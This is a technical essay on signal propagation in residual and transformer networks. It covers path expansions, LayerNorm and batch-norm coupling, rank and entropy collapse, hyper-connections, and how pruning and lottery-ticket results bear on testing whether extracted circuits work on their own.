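A network with skip connections offers a signal many routes. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, made them visible by substituting each block's formula into the next. For three blocks f₁, f₂ and f₃ and the input y₀, the output is

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

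A signal can go through each block or skip it, so three blocks give 8 paths and n blocks give 2ⁿ. One can think of a circuit as a few of these paths, but they may not work without the others.

This is correct if the blocks are linear. With fᵢ(y) = Aᵢy, the output is (I + A₃)(I + A₂)(I + A₁)y₀. This expands into eight separate terms, and deleting one leaves the other seven unchanged. Elhage and colleagues use this kind of expansion for transformers with attention but no MLPs. A one-layer model splits into one path through each head and a direct path from the embedding to the logits, which can only capture statistics of word pairs. The split is exact if the attention weights are held fixed and LayerNorm is left out.

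When blocks are nonlinear, the output no longer separates into contributions from individual paths. Suppose that f₂ outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. Let y₀ = 0.6 and f₁(y₀) = 0.6. The second block receives their sum, 1.2, and outputs 0.2. Either input alone would have produced zero, so the 0.2 can't be attributed to either path. Veit and colleagues themselves point out that a block's input mixes the results of every configuration of the blocks before it.

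They nevertheless concluded from deletion experiments that paths do not depend strongly on each other. In a trained image classifier with 54 blocks, removing almost any single block made no noticeable difference to performance, while removing any layer of a 15-layer plain network reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing up to 10 blocks from the classifier lowered its performance only slightly, but removing 20 lowered it severely. The error also rose gradually as the order of the blocks was shuffled further.

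These results show redundancy more clearly than independence. Deleting 10 of 54 blocks leaves only one in 1,024 paths intact, but each surviving block still receives the sum of most of its usual inputs. A circuit test removes far more of the network. The classifier also used batch normalization, so the deletions did not rescale the surviving contributions as they would in a transformer.

Paths are exact units for describing the network's response to small changes, because the Jacobian of the whole network expands into one term per path. Veit and colleagues measured these terms by running the full network forward and then sending the gradient back along one path at a time. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Most paths cross about 27 blocks, but nearly all of the gradient came from paths that cross 5 to 17. If every block reduced the gradient to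 a quarter, the total contribution would peak for paths that cross about 11 blocks. But each derivative depends on the activations at its block, which the full network produced. A path therefore describes how the intact network responds to small changes, and a circuit cut out along the same path can respond differently.

### How LayerNorm ties components together

LayerNorm makes even separate linear contributions depend on each other. It first subtracts the vector's average, which can be done for each contribution on its own. Let u₁, …, u_k be the contributions of the embedding and all earlier components at one position, each with its average already subtracted, and let d be the number of entries in each. The LayerNorm scale s is the root mean square of their sum, so that

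s² = (1/d) (Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ uᵢ · uⱼ),

and the next component receives

u₁/s + u₂/s + … + u_k/s.

If deleting some contributions changes the scale from s to s′, the survivors all grow or shrink by the factor s/s′.

Suppose two components write to a stream with four dimensions. Component A writes (3, −3, 3, −3) and component B writes (4, 4, −4, −4). Both vectors have an average of zero, they are perpendicular, and their root mean squares are 3 and 4. Their sum is (7, 1, −1, −7), with root mean square 5. LayerNorm divides the sum by 5, so A's part becomes (0.6, −0.6, 0.6, −0.6). Deleting B lowers the divisor to 3, and A's part becomes (1, −1, 1, −1), 67% larger than before, although A's own output has not changed.

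With frozen normalization, the scale stays at 5 and A's part stays at 0.6. If B's output varies between prompts, and its average has root mean square 2 and is still perpendicular to A, then mean ablation gives a scale of √13 ≈ 3.6 and A's part is 0.83. Replacing B with a constant vector of root mean square 4, in a direction that no later component uses, would restore the scale exactly in this example, but only approximately if B's size depends on the prompt.

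Deletion can also shrink what remains. Suppose that B instead writes (−2, 2, −2, 2), partly cancelling A. The sum has root mean square 1, and A's part after LayerNorm has magnitude 3 in each entry. Deleting B reduces that magnitude to 1. In general, the remaining contributions grow only if the deletion shortens the total vector. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* describes the usual case, in which ablation makes the stream smaller and so amplifies the other contributions.

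A change of scale matters because later components are not linear. A neuron that switches on when A's part exceeds 0.8 is off in the first example but on once B is deleted. Attention is even more sensitive because an attention score is a product of two vectors, one from the position that receives information and one from the position that supplies it. If both vectors come from A-like signals that grow by 67%, the score becomes 2.8 times as large. If two positions' scores differ by 1 before the deletion, attention is split 73% to 27% between them, and afterward it is split 94% to 6%.

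RMSNorm, which is LayerNorm without the mean subtraction, couples components in the same way. Both also limit the growth of the residual stream when applied to each block's input (pre-norm). Each block with random weights then receives a vector of the same size and adds about the same amount to the stream's mean square. Fifty ReLU blocks that each add 0.5 raise the mean square from 1 to 26, whereas without normalization they would multiply it by about 640 million.

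### Batch normalization

Batch normalization, common in image networks, does not couple contributions at inference. During training it rescales each activation by its average and variance over a batch of examples. According to *Batch Normalization* (2015), a trained network uses fixed statistics for the whole population of examples instead, so the step becomes

y = γ(x − E[x]) / √(Var[x] + ε) + β,

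where γ and β are learned and ε is a small constant. Everything except x is now a stored number. The formula is a linear function of a single activation, and neighbouring weights can absorb it completely.

If the example above used a stored standard deviation of 5 instead of LayerNorm, A's part would be 0.6 with or without B. Batch normalization thus resembles frozen normalization, except that its constants are averages over many inputs and don't require running the intact network on the current input. These constants still come from the intact network, so after a large deletion they no longer match the activations, and a signal that has become too small stays too small. Recomputing them on the reduced network corrects the signal's size but makes the constants depend on which parts remain.

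### Rank collapse and entropy collapse

Attention contains another shared denominator. Each head turns its scores into weights with softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides by the sum, so that the weights add up to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* gives an example in which three positions have values 1, 1 and 0 and weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both are removed.

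*Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) calculates how signals pass through random attention layers. For a sequence of T tokens of normalized size, it sets the standard deviation of the scores to β√(ln T), where β measures the scale of the weights that produce the scores. It includes ln T because the largest of T random scores lies about √(2 ln T) standard deviations above the average. The exponential of that score is about T^(√2·β), while the sum of the exponentials over all tokens is about T^(1 + β²/2). For small β, the sum is far larger than any single term. The two estimates become equal at β = √2, the critical value for unrelated tokens, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.7 for 1,024 tokens. If the tokens have a cosine similarity c, the critical value rises to √(2/(1 − c)).

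Below the critical value, attention spreads almost evenly, so every position receives nearly the same average. Without skip connections, all tokens soon have the same vector, which is called rank collapse. Above the critical value, a few tokens dominate, and the random starting weights determine which ones. At twice the critical value, attention is as concentrated as if it were split equally between two tokens. This concentration is called entropy collapse, and it makes training unstable. Skip connections counteract rank collapse by preserving the differences between tokens, but they don't counteract entropy collapse because the attention weights inside the head stay just as concentrated.

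How well skip connections work depends on where LayerNorm is placed, and we can work this out by hand using Giorlandino and Goldt's update rules. Each token's mean square, set to 1, consists of a part c that it shares with the other tokens and a part 1 − c of its own. Evenly spread attention with weights of standard size adds the same vector, with mean square c, to every token. With a skip connection of strength 1, the shared part doubles and the individual part stays the same.

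In the original post-norm design, LayerNorm acts on this sum, so the ratio c/(1 − c) doubles at every attention layer. Starting from c = 0.01, the individual part falls to about 9% of the total after 10 layers and to 0.01% after 20. In a pre-norm network, LayerNorm acts only on the head's input, and each layer adds at most 1 to the shared part. The individual part is still about 8% after 20 layers and 2.4% after 50. This calculation leaves out MLPs. Giorlandino and Goldt included them and also found that rank collapse comes much later in pre-norm networks.

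Giorlandino and Goldt summarize the theory in a trainability diagram for a 60-layer model in the style of BERT, a post-norm transformer in which every position can attend to every other. One axis is β and the other is the strength of the skip connections around attention. Above a critical β, entropy collapse occurs whatever the skip strength. Below it, weak skip connections lead to rank collapse, and strong ones make the model trainable. The critical β does not depend on depth, but deeper models need stronger skip connections. To test this, they trained models on a dataset of simple stories from two starting points in each region. The models that started in either form of collapse failed to learn.

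The theory assumes very long sequences and random weights. It predicts that the gradients for the weights that produce the attention scores vanish in exactly the region where training works. Giorlandino and Goldt explain that the embeddings still receive gradients through the skip connections, and that the first update breaks the symmetry that the prediction depends on. In models that generate text from left to right, the theory describes only later positions, because early tokens have too little context.

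Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026) proved in *Homogenized Transformers* that tokens can cluster even when every layer and head has its own independent random weights. Much of the earlier mathematics had assumed that all layers share the same weights, so that one operation repeats and its effects build up. Independent layers lack this repetition, but when attention is spread out, each layer pushes all tokens in the same random direction, and after normalization they are more alike than before.

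For nearly even attention, in many dimensions, the average similarity u of the tokens follows the logistic equation

du/dt = u(1 − u),

under which u/(1 − u) grows as eᵗ. This is the continuous version of the doubling in the post-norm calculation. For standard Gaussian weights, t is about η²L/H, where η is the factor that multiplies the attention output, L the number of layers and H the number of heads averaged in each. Setting η = 1/√L makes t equal to 1/H at any depth, so the scaling that stabilizes the Jacobian also limits rank collapse. Starting from u = 0.01 with one head, the similarity rises only to about 0.027.

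Sharp attention also delays clustering, because different tokens then copy from different places. In one such regime, Koubbi and colleagues found that the similarity of two tokens barely changes until t is comparable to the number of dimensions. But Giorlandino and Goldt identify sharp attention as the cause of failed training, so preserving the differences between tokens is not enough to make a network trainable.

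### Hyper-connections

Developers of large language models now use this kind of analysis to redesign the skip connection. Hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, replace the single residual stream with n parallel streams, typically four. At each layer, the network combines the streams into one input for the block, mixes them with an n × n matrix H, and distributes the block's output among them. An ordinary skip connection has the number 1 in place of H.

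Across many layers, the signal passes through the product H_L ⋯ H₂H₁, which behaves like the product of layer Jacobians in a plain network. If each matrix enlarges a signal by 14%, 61 of them enlarge it by a factor of about 3,000, and if each shrinks it by 14%, about 0.01% remains. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) observed this problem at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the largest gain of the product peaked at about 3,000, and the training loss suddenly rose at around step 12,000.

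Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes each H doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are nonnegative and every row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is therefore a weighted average of the old ones, so none of its values can exceed the largest value in the old streams. Because the columns sum to 1, the sum over all streams stays constant. A doubly stochastic matrix has no singular value above 1, and a product of such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so these properties hold at any depth. To obtain H, the network exponentiates each entry of a learned matrix, then rescales the rows and columns in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximately doubly stochastic, and the measured gain of the product reached about 1.6.

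| Connection in the 27-billion-parameter model | Peak gain | BBH | DROP | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skip connection | 1 | 43.8 | 47.0 | 22.0 | 59.0 |
| Hyper-connections | about 3,000 | 48.9 | 51.6 | 26.4 | 63.0 |
| mHC | about 1.6 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 26.0 | 63.4 |

The last four columns are scores on tests of reasoning, reading comprehension, mathematics and general knowledge. Unconstrained mixing already gave most of the improvement over the ordinary connection, so the constraint mainly adds stability. At the end of training, mHC's loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's, and training took 6.7% longer. In preliminary experiments by Xie and colleagues, unconstrained hyper-connections reduced the loss by 0.027, and mixing between streams accounted for 0.022 of that.

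Doubly stochastic matrices prevent signals from exploding, but they can still destroy information. If each of two streams receives 95% of itself and 5% of the other at every layer, their average never changes, but the difference between them shrinks by a tenth per layer and falls to 0.5% of its original size after 50 layers. *cmHC* (2026) calls this over-mixing and proves that differences between streams can disappear exponentially with depth. It also reports the opposite problem in a variant of mHC, where the learned matrices stayed close to their initial values, which only passed each stream on or swapped it with another, so the streams hardly exchanged information. The remedy in *cmHC* is to force a little mixing in the early layers only, and the paper tests it on models with up to 300 billion parameters.

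Hyper-connections remove the guarantee that a circuit's signal keeps the same route through layers where the circuit has no components. The mixing matrices in mHC depend partly on the current contents of all the streams, so deleting components outside the circuit would alter that route. None of these papers tests this, but it follows from the equations.

### A small circuit in a shared stream

The equations for ordinary skip connections can be used to estimate what happens to a small circuit when the rest of a random network is deleted. As an example, suppose a pre-norm network has 50 blocks, and the embedding and every block write vectors of mean square 1 in unrelated directions. The circuit consists of blocks 5, 20 and 40, each using the output of the one before. When the other 47 blocks are deleted, the stream still carries block 5's output to block 20 unchanged, whereas in a plain chain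 the deletion would cut the connection.

The signal from block 5 to block 20 is larger after normalization in the standalone circuit than in the full network. In the full network, block 20 receives the sum of 20 vectors, and the part from block 5 has a root mean square of 1/√20, or 0.22. In the standalone circuit, only the embedding and block 5 contribute to the sum, and the same part measures 0.71, which is 3.2 times as large. The factor is 3.7 for the signal from block 20 to block 40 and 3.6 at the normalization before the logits. A separate constant at each point would correct all three sizes, but a single constant would not. In a trained network, the right constants would also vary with the prompt.

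The circuit's share of the mean square of block 20's input rises from 5% to 50%. This helps if the deleted background was only interference, but any neurons in block 20 that needed a constant input from the background to be active no longer receive it. Attention heads can fail by becoming too selective or not selective enough. If both the query and the key come from the circuit, the attention score at block 20 becomes 10 times as large, which turns a preference of 62% to 38% between two positions into 99% to 1%. If the deleted components supplied the features that distinguished positions, the scores become nearly equal and the head returns an average over all positions.

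Smaller block outputs weaken this coupling. Multiplying each block's output in the same network by 1/√50 keeps the embedding's share of the stream's mean square to at least half throughout, and deleting the other blocks then enlarges the circuit's signals by less than 40%. The size of a trained model's block outputs, relative to what is already in the stream, therefore partly determines how strongly the model depends on the shared scale.

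The deleted parts may also have removed old information from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that information written to the stream persists until some layer removes it, and that the stream has far fewer dimensions than the components that use it have combined. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. They saw hints that some neurons and heads erase earlier contributions by writing the negative of those contributions. Such a component might look irrelevant to a circuit's task, but without it the circuit would have to read its signal alongside information the full model erases.

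## Pruned networks: calculations and training experiments

Deleting whole blocks from a residual network leaves the inside of the remaining blocks unchanged, but pruning and some circuit searches also remove individual weights within layers. If the remaining weights are a random sample, mean-field theory can predict the effect directly. None of the cited papers makes this prediction for circuits, so the random-mask calculations below are new, although they only insert a mask into the recursions of the last two sections.

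### A random mask on a plain network

A mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights survive. Suppose that each weight survives with probability p, whatever its value, and that the same mask applies to every input. This p is the keep fraction. In the sum that gives the mean square at a neuron, a share 1 − p of the terms now vanishes, so pσ_w² takes the place of σ_w² in every equation. A ReLU network at the edge of chaos has σ_w² = 2, and its size recursion becomes

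q(l) = p q(l−1) + σ_b².

Without biases, the mean square falls by a factor of p at every layer. With p = 0.05, 12 layers reduce it to 0.05¹², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its original value, and an activation of typical size 1 shrinks to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Most of these activations would become zero in the 16-bit format float16, whose smallest positive value is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A 32-bit format can represent them, so rescaling can undo the shrinkage. Multiplying every surviving weight by 1/√p, about 4.5, restores the critical variance. Multiplying the output once by 64 million also restores the output's scale.

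Biases change this, because the mask leaves them in place. For ReLU, χ₁ then equals p, and the depth scale is −1/ln p, which is 1.4 layers at p = 0.5 and a third of a layer at p = 0.05. In a 12-layer network that keeps half its weights, a small difference between two inputs shrinks to 0.02% of its original mean square, or 1.6% of its original length. The signal as a whole settles at a mean square of 2σ_b², almost all of which comes from the biases. Schoenholz and colleagues' limit of six depth scales would allow ordinary training up to about nine layers at p = 0.5 and two layers at p = 0.05.

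Restoring the size of the signal does not restore the original function. To see this, feed the same input to the intact network and to the masked one, both without biases, and let c be the correlation between their signals at a given layer. The two networks share the surviving weights, but only the intact one has the rest. One more layer gives

c(l) = √p · f(c(l−1)), with f(c) = (c arcsin c + √(1 − c²))/π + c/2,

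where f is the correlation function for ReLU that Hayou, Ton and colleagues (2020) list in *Robust Pruning at Initialization*. At p = 0.5 the correlation starts at 1, drops to 0.71 after one layer and 0.53 after two, and settles at 0.37. Even that remainder has nothing to do with the input. If the two networks receive unrelated inputs, their correlation also settles at 0.37, because of the positive component that all ReLU signals share. By layer 12, the masked network's response to a particular input has almost nothing in common with the intact network's response to it.

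So a random half of a random network, once rescaled, is another random network of the same kind. Its signals have the right size and its inputs stay distinguishable, but it computes something different from the original network. In terms of the four requirements set out earlier, rescaling can help part of a network work standalone, but it doesn't ensure that the part works by the same computation.

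### The same mask in a residual network

In a network of 12 residual blocks, each block adds Wφ(x) to the stream x, again with ReLU, weight variance 2 and no biases. Each block multiplies the mean square of the stream by 1 + p. The 12 blocks together multiply it by 2¹² = 4,096 when intact (p = 1), and by 1.05¹², or about 1.8, when p = 0.05.

The signal doesn't fade here, because the skip connections carry the input through regardless of the mask. The problem is the final normalization, which divides the intact stream by 64 and the masked stream by only 1.3, so any component the mask leaves unchanged comes out about 48 times larger than in the intact network. The input vector, for example, makes up 0.02% of the intact stream's mean square and 56% of the masked stream's.

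Scaling each block's output by 1/√L almost removes the problem. With L = 12, the mean square grows 2.6-fold in the intact network and 1.05-fold in the masked one, and the normalization enlarges the remainder only 1.6-fold. Pre-norm networks lie in between, with each intact block adding 1 to the mean square and each masked block adding p.

| 12 ReLU layers or blocks, no biases | Final mean square, intact | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | Intact size ÷ size at p = 0.05 |
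|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | 1 | 0.0002 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 64 million |
| Residual | 4,096 | 130 | 1.8 | 48 |
| Residual, outputs times 1/√12 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| Residual, pre-norm | 13 | 7 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Modern language models are closest to the last row. Their MLPs have two weight matrices with no normalization between them, so masking both multiplies the mean square of a block's output by p², which is 0.25% at p = 0.05. The residual stream then contains little besides the original embedding, so the network computes very little but still preserves its input, whereas in a heavily masked plain network the signal shrinks to almost nothing.

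### Why the dropout result does not carry over

Schoenholz and colleagues proved that even slight dropout removes the edge of chaos, so information is lost within a finite depth. Their proof depends on drawing a new mask for every input, as dropout does in training. It therefore doesn't show that a circuit, which is a network with most parts switched off by a fixed mask, must lose information in the same way.

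Let two copies of the same input pass through a layer in which each neuron stays on with probability ρ. The copies receive different masks, so they come out different. Schoenholz and colleagues give the correlation after the layer as

1 − ((1 − ρ)/(ρq̄)) σ_w² E[φ²],

where q̄ is the mean square with dropout. If there are no biases, this simplifies to ρ. With 5% of neurons off, two identical inputs therefore have a correlation of 0.95 after one layer, and a correlation of 1 can't persist at any weight variance.

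A circuit uses the same mask for every input, so two copies of an input remain identical at every layer, and p enters the equation for the overlap of two signals in the same way as the equation for their size. The edge of chaos still exists, but at a weight variance 1/p times as large.

Resample ablation is closer to dropout if the experimenter draws a new replacement prompt for every run. Two runs on the same input then receive different background values, and this noise spreads through the later layers. Zero ablation and mean ablation don't add this noise.

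### Pruning before training

Experiments on pruning at initialization test these ideas by selecting connections in a random, untrained network, deleting the rest and training what remains. SNIP (2018) scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. It then keeps the weights with the highest scores across the whole network.

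Because the scores contain gradients, they depend on how signals propagate. SNIP deletes weights from the first layers first in the ordered phase, where those layers receive the smallest gradients, and from the last layers first in the chaotic phase. At the edge, scores stay similar in size across layers. If a layer of a plain network loses all its weights, which is called layer collapse, no information about the input gets past it. Hayou and colleagues proved that this happens at lower sparsity (the share of weights removed) the further the network starts from the edge. In one strongly ordered network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the first layer had lost all its weights when SNIP had removed about 22% of the network's weights, on average over ten simulations.

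The ranking depends on how unevenly the network scales signals across different directions and layers, and a very weak signal need not distort it. In *A Signal Propagation Perspective for Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Lee, Ajanthan and colleagues (2019) pruned seven-layer tanh networks with different initial weight sizes. With the smallest weights, the mean singular value of the input-output Jacobian was only 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, but the largest singular value was less than five times the smallest. After pruning and training, these networks reached an error of 2.7% on handwritten digits. With much larger weights, the largest singular value was about 300 billion times the smallest. In that case SNIP emptied the middle layers, and the error was 90%, no better than guessing.

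Pruning moves a plain network off the edge of chaos, even if it was initialized there. Hayou and colleagues therefore multiply the surviving weights in each layer by a factor that restores the critical variance. For a random mask that keeps a fraction p of the weights, this factor is 1/√p. For other masks, they compute it from the squares of the surviving weights. They tested this rescaling on convolutional networks without skip connections, using SNIP to remove half of the weights. The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits, where guessing scores about 10%.

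| Initial weights | 10 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered phase | 98.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Edge of chaos | 98.2% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Edge of chaos, rescaled after pruning | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.2% |

At 100 layers, rescaling, which takes one multiplication per layer, raises accuracy from chance to near-perfect. The unrescaled 50-layer network did better than expected from the random-mask calculation for p = 0.5 with biases. One reason is that SNIP tends to keep large weights, so its masks preserve more of the variance than random ones.

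Residual networks don't need the trick, and Hayou and colleagues proved that they stay at the edge of chaos after pruning. Their weakness is that the mean square of the SNIP scores grows exponentially with the number of blocks, which makes the choice of weights erratic. Scaling block outputs by 1/√L cures this too. On CIFAR-10, the scaling made little difference to a residual network with 104 layers until the mask became extremely sparse:

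| Weights removed | SNIP | SNIP with 1/√L scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| 98% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| 99.5% | 33.6% | 87.5% |
| 99.9% | 10.1% | 72.7% |

The unpruned network scored 94.9%. The 33.6% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 33.3, which would fit two runs at chance level and one near 80%. Apparently only some masks left the network trainable. In a 32-layer network the gap at 99.5% was only two percentage points, so the instability grows with depth.

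Lee and colleagues corrected the Jacobian more thoroughly. They found that its singular values fall as sparsity rises, and faster with random masks than with SNIP masks. At 90% sparsity, a randomly pruned network took more than ten times as long to train as one pruned by SNIP. To restore isometry, they used gradient descent to adjust the surviving weights in each layer so that the masked matrix M came as close as possible to satisfying MᵀM = I, the condition for an orthogonal matrix. This adjustment uses no training data. The singular values returned almost to their level before pruning, and training sped up greatly, even with random masks.

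With isometry restored, networks with SNIP's masks still trained faster than those with random masks, and the unpruned network trained faster than either. In larger image classifiers at 90% sparsity, restoring isometry lowered the final error only slightly, such as from 8.88% to 8.78% in a 110-layer residual network. Signal propagation can therefore determine whether a sparse plain network trains at all, but it affects the final result much less in networks with skip connections.

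All these networks learned their task after pruning. The experiments show which sparse structures can carry a signal well enough for training, but they don't show whether part of a trained network works without further training once the rest is removed.

### Pruning after training

Pruning a trained network comes closer to extracting a circuit. In *Dynamical Isometry*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021) removed the neurons or filters with the smallest weights from trained networks. The larger the share they removed, the lower the mean singular value fell, and fine-tuning raised it again.

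They also tried to restore isometry before fine-tuning, by replacing each surviving weight matrix with a nearby orthogonal one. They tested this on a seven-layer network without nonlinearities, after removing 90% of the neurons in each pruned layer. After 90 rounds of fine-tuning, accuracy was 92.7% with the repair, about the same as before pruning, and 87.6% without it. But a network of the same small size trained from scratch reached 92.8%, so the recovered accuracy is weak evidence that the repaired weights still contained what the original network had learned. With nonlinearities, the repair helped one small convolutional network and slightly harmed a fully connected ReLU network.

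Inherited weights can still improve accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a 34-layer residual network pruned at a ratio of 90% reached 61.3% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 59.0% when trained from scratch. An 18-layer network pruned at the same ratio did worse after fine-tuning than when trained from scratch.

In *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) deleted the smallest weights of trained image classifiers, left the remaining weights unchanged, and measured the variance of the activations at each layer. In MobileNet with 90% of its weights deleted, the variance fell below a tenth of its original value after layer 22. A small residual network at the same sparsity assigned 99.4% of CIFAR-10 images to a single class.

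The cause they identify is batch normalization with outdated constants, which leaves a weakened signal weak. The next pruned layer weakens it further, and the losses multiply. Saikumar and Varghese recomputed only the stored averages and variances, by running 6,400 training images through the pruned network. At 80% sparsity on ImageNet, this gave the following accuracies:

| Network | Old constants | Recomputed constants |
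|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.1% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 4.1% | 64.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.9% | 68.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | under 4.1% | 78.9% |

In ResNeXt-101, the surviving fifth of the weights could evidently do most of what the full network did once the signal had the right size. This is strong evidence that part of a trained network can look useless for reasons unrelated to its own weights. It also affects how to interpret circuit tests. Constants from the intact network count as outside help, but here they broke the pruned network, which worked far better without them. A circuit that fails with frozen normalization could likewise succeed when the scales are recomputed.

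Even after the repair, MobileNet remained far below its unpruned accuracy of 72.0%. The small residual network, pruned to 90% sparsity, classified 49.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after the repair, compared with 91.6% before pruning. In these cases, either the deleted weights mattered or the repair was too crude.

In *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026) give evidence for both. They point out that pruning damages a layer's channels (the outputs of its convolutional filters) very unevenly. Some keep most of their variance and others lose nearly all of it. A single correction for the whole layer is too large for the healthy channels and amplifies noise in the dead ones.

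Their method computes a factor for each channel i, namely γᵢ = √(dᵢ/vᵢ), where dᵢ is the channel's variance in the intact network and vᵢ its variance after pruning. It then pulls the factor towards 1 for channels with little variance left:

final factor = sᵢγᵢ + (1 − sᵢ), with sᵢ = vᵢ/(vᵢ + λ),

where λ is the median of the pruned variances in the layer. Suppose that dᵢ = 1 for two channels and that λ = 0.1. A channel that kept a variance of 0.3 gets a factor of 1.6, close to the full correction of 1.8. A channel that kept only 0.0001 would need a factor of 100, and the method gives it 1.1. In effect it gives up on that channel.

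With 90% of weights removed from ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network that scored 93.3% on CIFAR-10 before pruning, they obtained:

| Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Recomputed batch normalization | 28.0% |
| The same, after one factor per layer | 41.0% |
| The same, after one adjusted factor per channel | 55.6% |

In a separate comparison, factors for each channel without the adjustment gave 29.3%, no better than recomputing batch normalization alone. The method therefore depends on the adjustment. This supports the distinction between a small signal, which can be enlarged to restore the computation, and a lost one, for which enlarging restores only the variance.

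VGG-16, an image classifier without skip connections, behaved differently. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, recomputing batch normalization gave 38.9% accuracy, and adding the factors lowered this to 29.6%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that without skip connections the signal has no way around the collapsed channels, so little recoverable information reaches the later layers. This agrees with the theory, but VGG-16 also differs from the residual networks in other ways.

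How much accuracy survives pruning also depends on the task. With 90% of its weights removed and only batch normalization recomputed, an 18-layer residual network fell from 97.3% to 90.0% accuracy on ten easily distinguished kinds of object, from 92.8% to 53.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 75.6% to 15.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A part of a network that can still make coarse distinctions may have lost the ability to make fine ones. Circuit studies that use only two possible answers, such as two names, could miss this loss.

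*How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability* (2026) uses the same repair for every mask it compares. It explains the collapse similarly, saying that the weakened activations fall outside the range that the later layers received in the intact network. Both studies concern convolutional networks, and Zhan and colleagues leave transformers to future work. A transformer recomputes its LayerNorm scales on every input, which does part of this repair automatically. But LayerNorm divides the whole vector by a single number, while recomputed batch normalization corrects each channel's average and spread separately. A pruned transformer's residual stream could therefore have the right overall size while individual components are still far too weak or too strong.

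### Lottery tickets

Research on lottery tickets gives a reason to doubt that a mask that works after pruning reveals something the network was already doing. Frankle and Carbin introduced the term in 2018. According to *Finding Strong Lottery Ticket Networks with Genetic Algorithms* (2024), they trained a network, pruned it, reset the surviving weights to their original random values and trained it again. The sparse network, which they called a winning ticket, learned about as fast as the full one and reached comparable accuracy. This shows that a subnetwork can learn a task, but a winning ticket still has to be trained, whereas a circuit must already perform the task.

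Ramanujan and colleagues found in 2020 that a random network contains strong lottery tickets, which are subnetworks that classify images well without any training of their weights. *Pruning Randomly Initialized Neural Networks with Iterative Randomization* (Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) describes edge-popup, the algorithm that searches for them. Every weight keeps its random value and receives a separate score. The network uses only the highest-scoring weights, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to reduce the error on labelled examples.

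Malach and colleagues proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) that this is no accident. For any target network with bounded weights, a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork with about the same accuracy. Chijiwa and colleagues give a short proof for the simplest target, f(x) = wx, with w between −1 and 1. It starts from the identity

wx = w·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(−x).

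Pruning a random network with one hidden layer can imitate a single weight w, since wx = w·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(−x). Each hidden neuron computes v·ReLU(ux), with its own u and v drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. A neuron with u close to 1 and v close to w approximates the first term, and one with u close to −1 and v close to −w approximates the second. Pruning deletes the rest. If u and v may each be off by ε/2, a given neuron fits a given term with probability at least ε²/16, so about (16/ε²) ln(2/δ) neurons per term are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. For an error of 0.1 and a 99% chance of success, imitating one weight takes about 17,000 neurons in total. A larger target network needs this construction for each of its weights.

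This is wasteful, and later proofs need far fewer neurons because they approximate each target weight with a sum of several random weights instead of a single one. Twenty random numbers have about a million subset sums, and one of them is probably very close to the target. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) uses this idea to show that the random network needs to be wider only by a logarithmic factor. As *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) states the result, a random network with m parameters contains an approximation of any target network with up to m/log₂(1/ε) parameters, ignoring a constant factor. According to *Finding Everything within Random Binary Networks* (2021), even random weights of +1 and −1 suffice if the network is somewhat wider and deeper.

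These theorems cover any target, so one large random network contains a subnetwork that labels cats as cats and another that labels them as dogs, although the full network did neither before the search. Finding a subnetwork that performs a task on its own therefore does not prove that the full network performed the task that way, or at all. The subnetwork is sufficient for the task, but the search may have created its computation by choosing which weights to keep.

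How serious this objection is depends on how much freedom the search has. Choosing 1,000 connections out of a million allows about 2¹¹⁴⁰⁰ masks, so the choice can hold up to 11,400 bits of information about the task. Choosing 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, as in the indirect-object circuit, can hold only about 95 bits. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to masks over single weights than to circuits made of whole heads. A search on an untrained network of the same shape would provide a baseline. If that search needs many more connections to reach the same accuracy, training evidently contributed much of what the mask uses.

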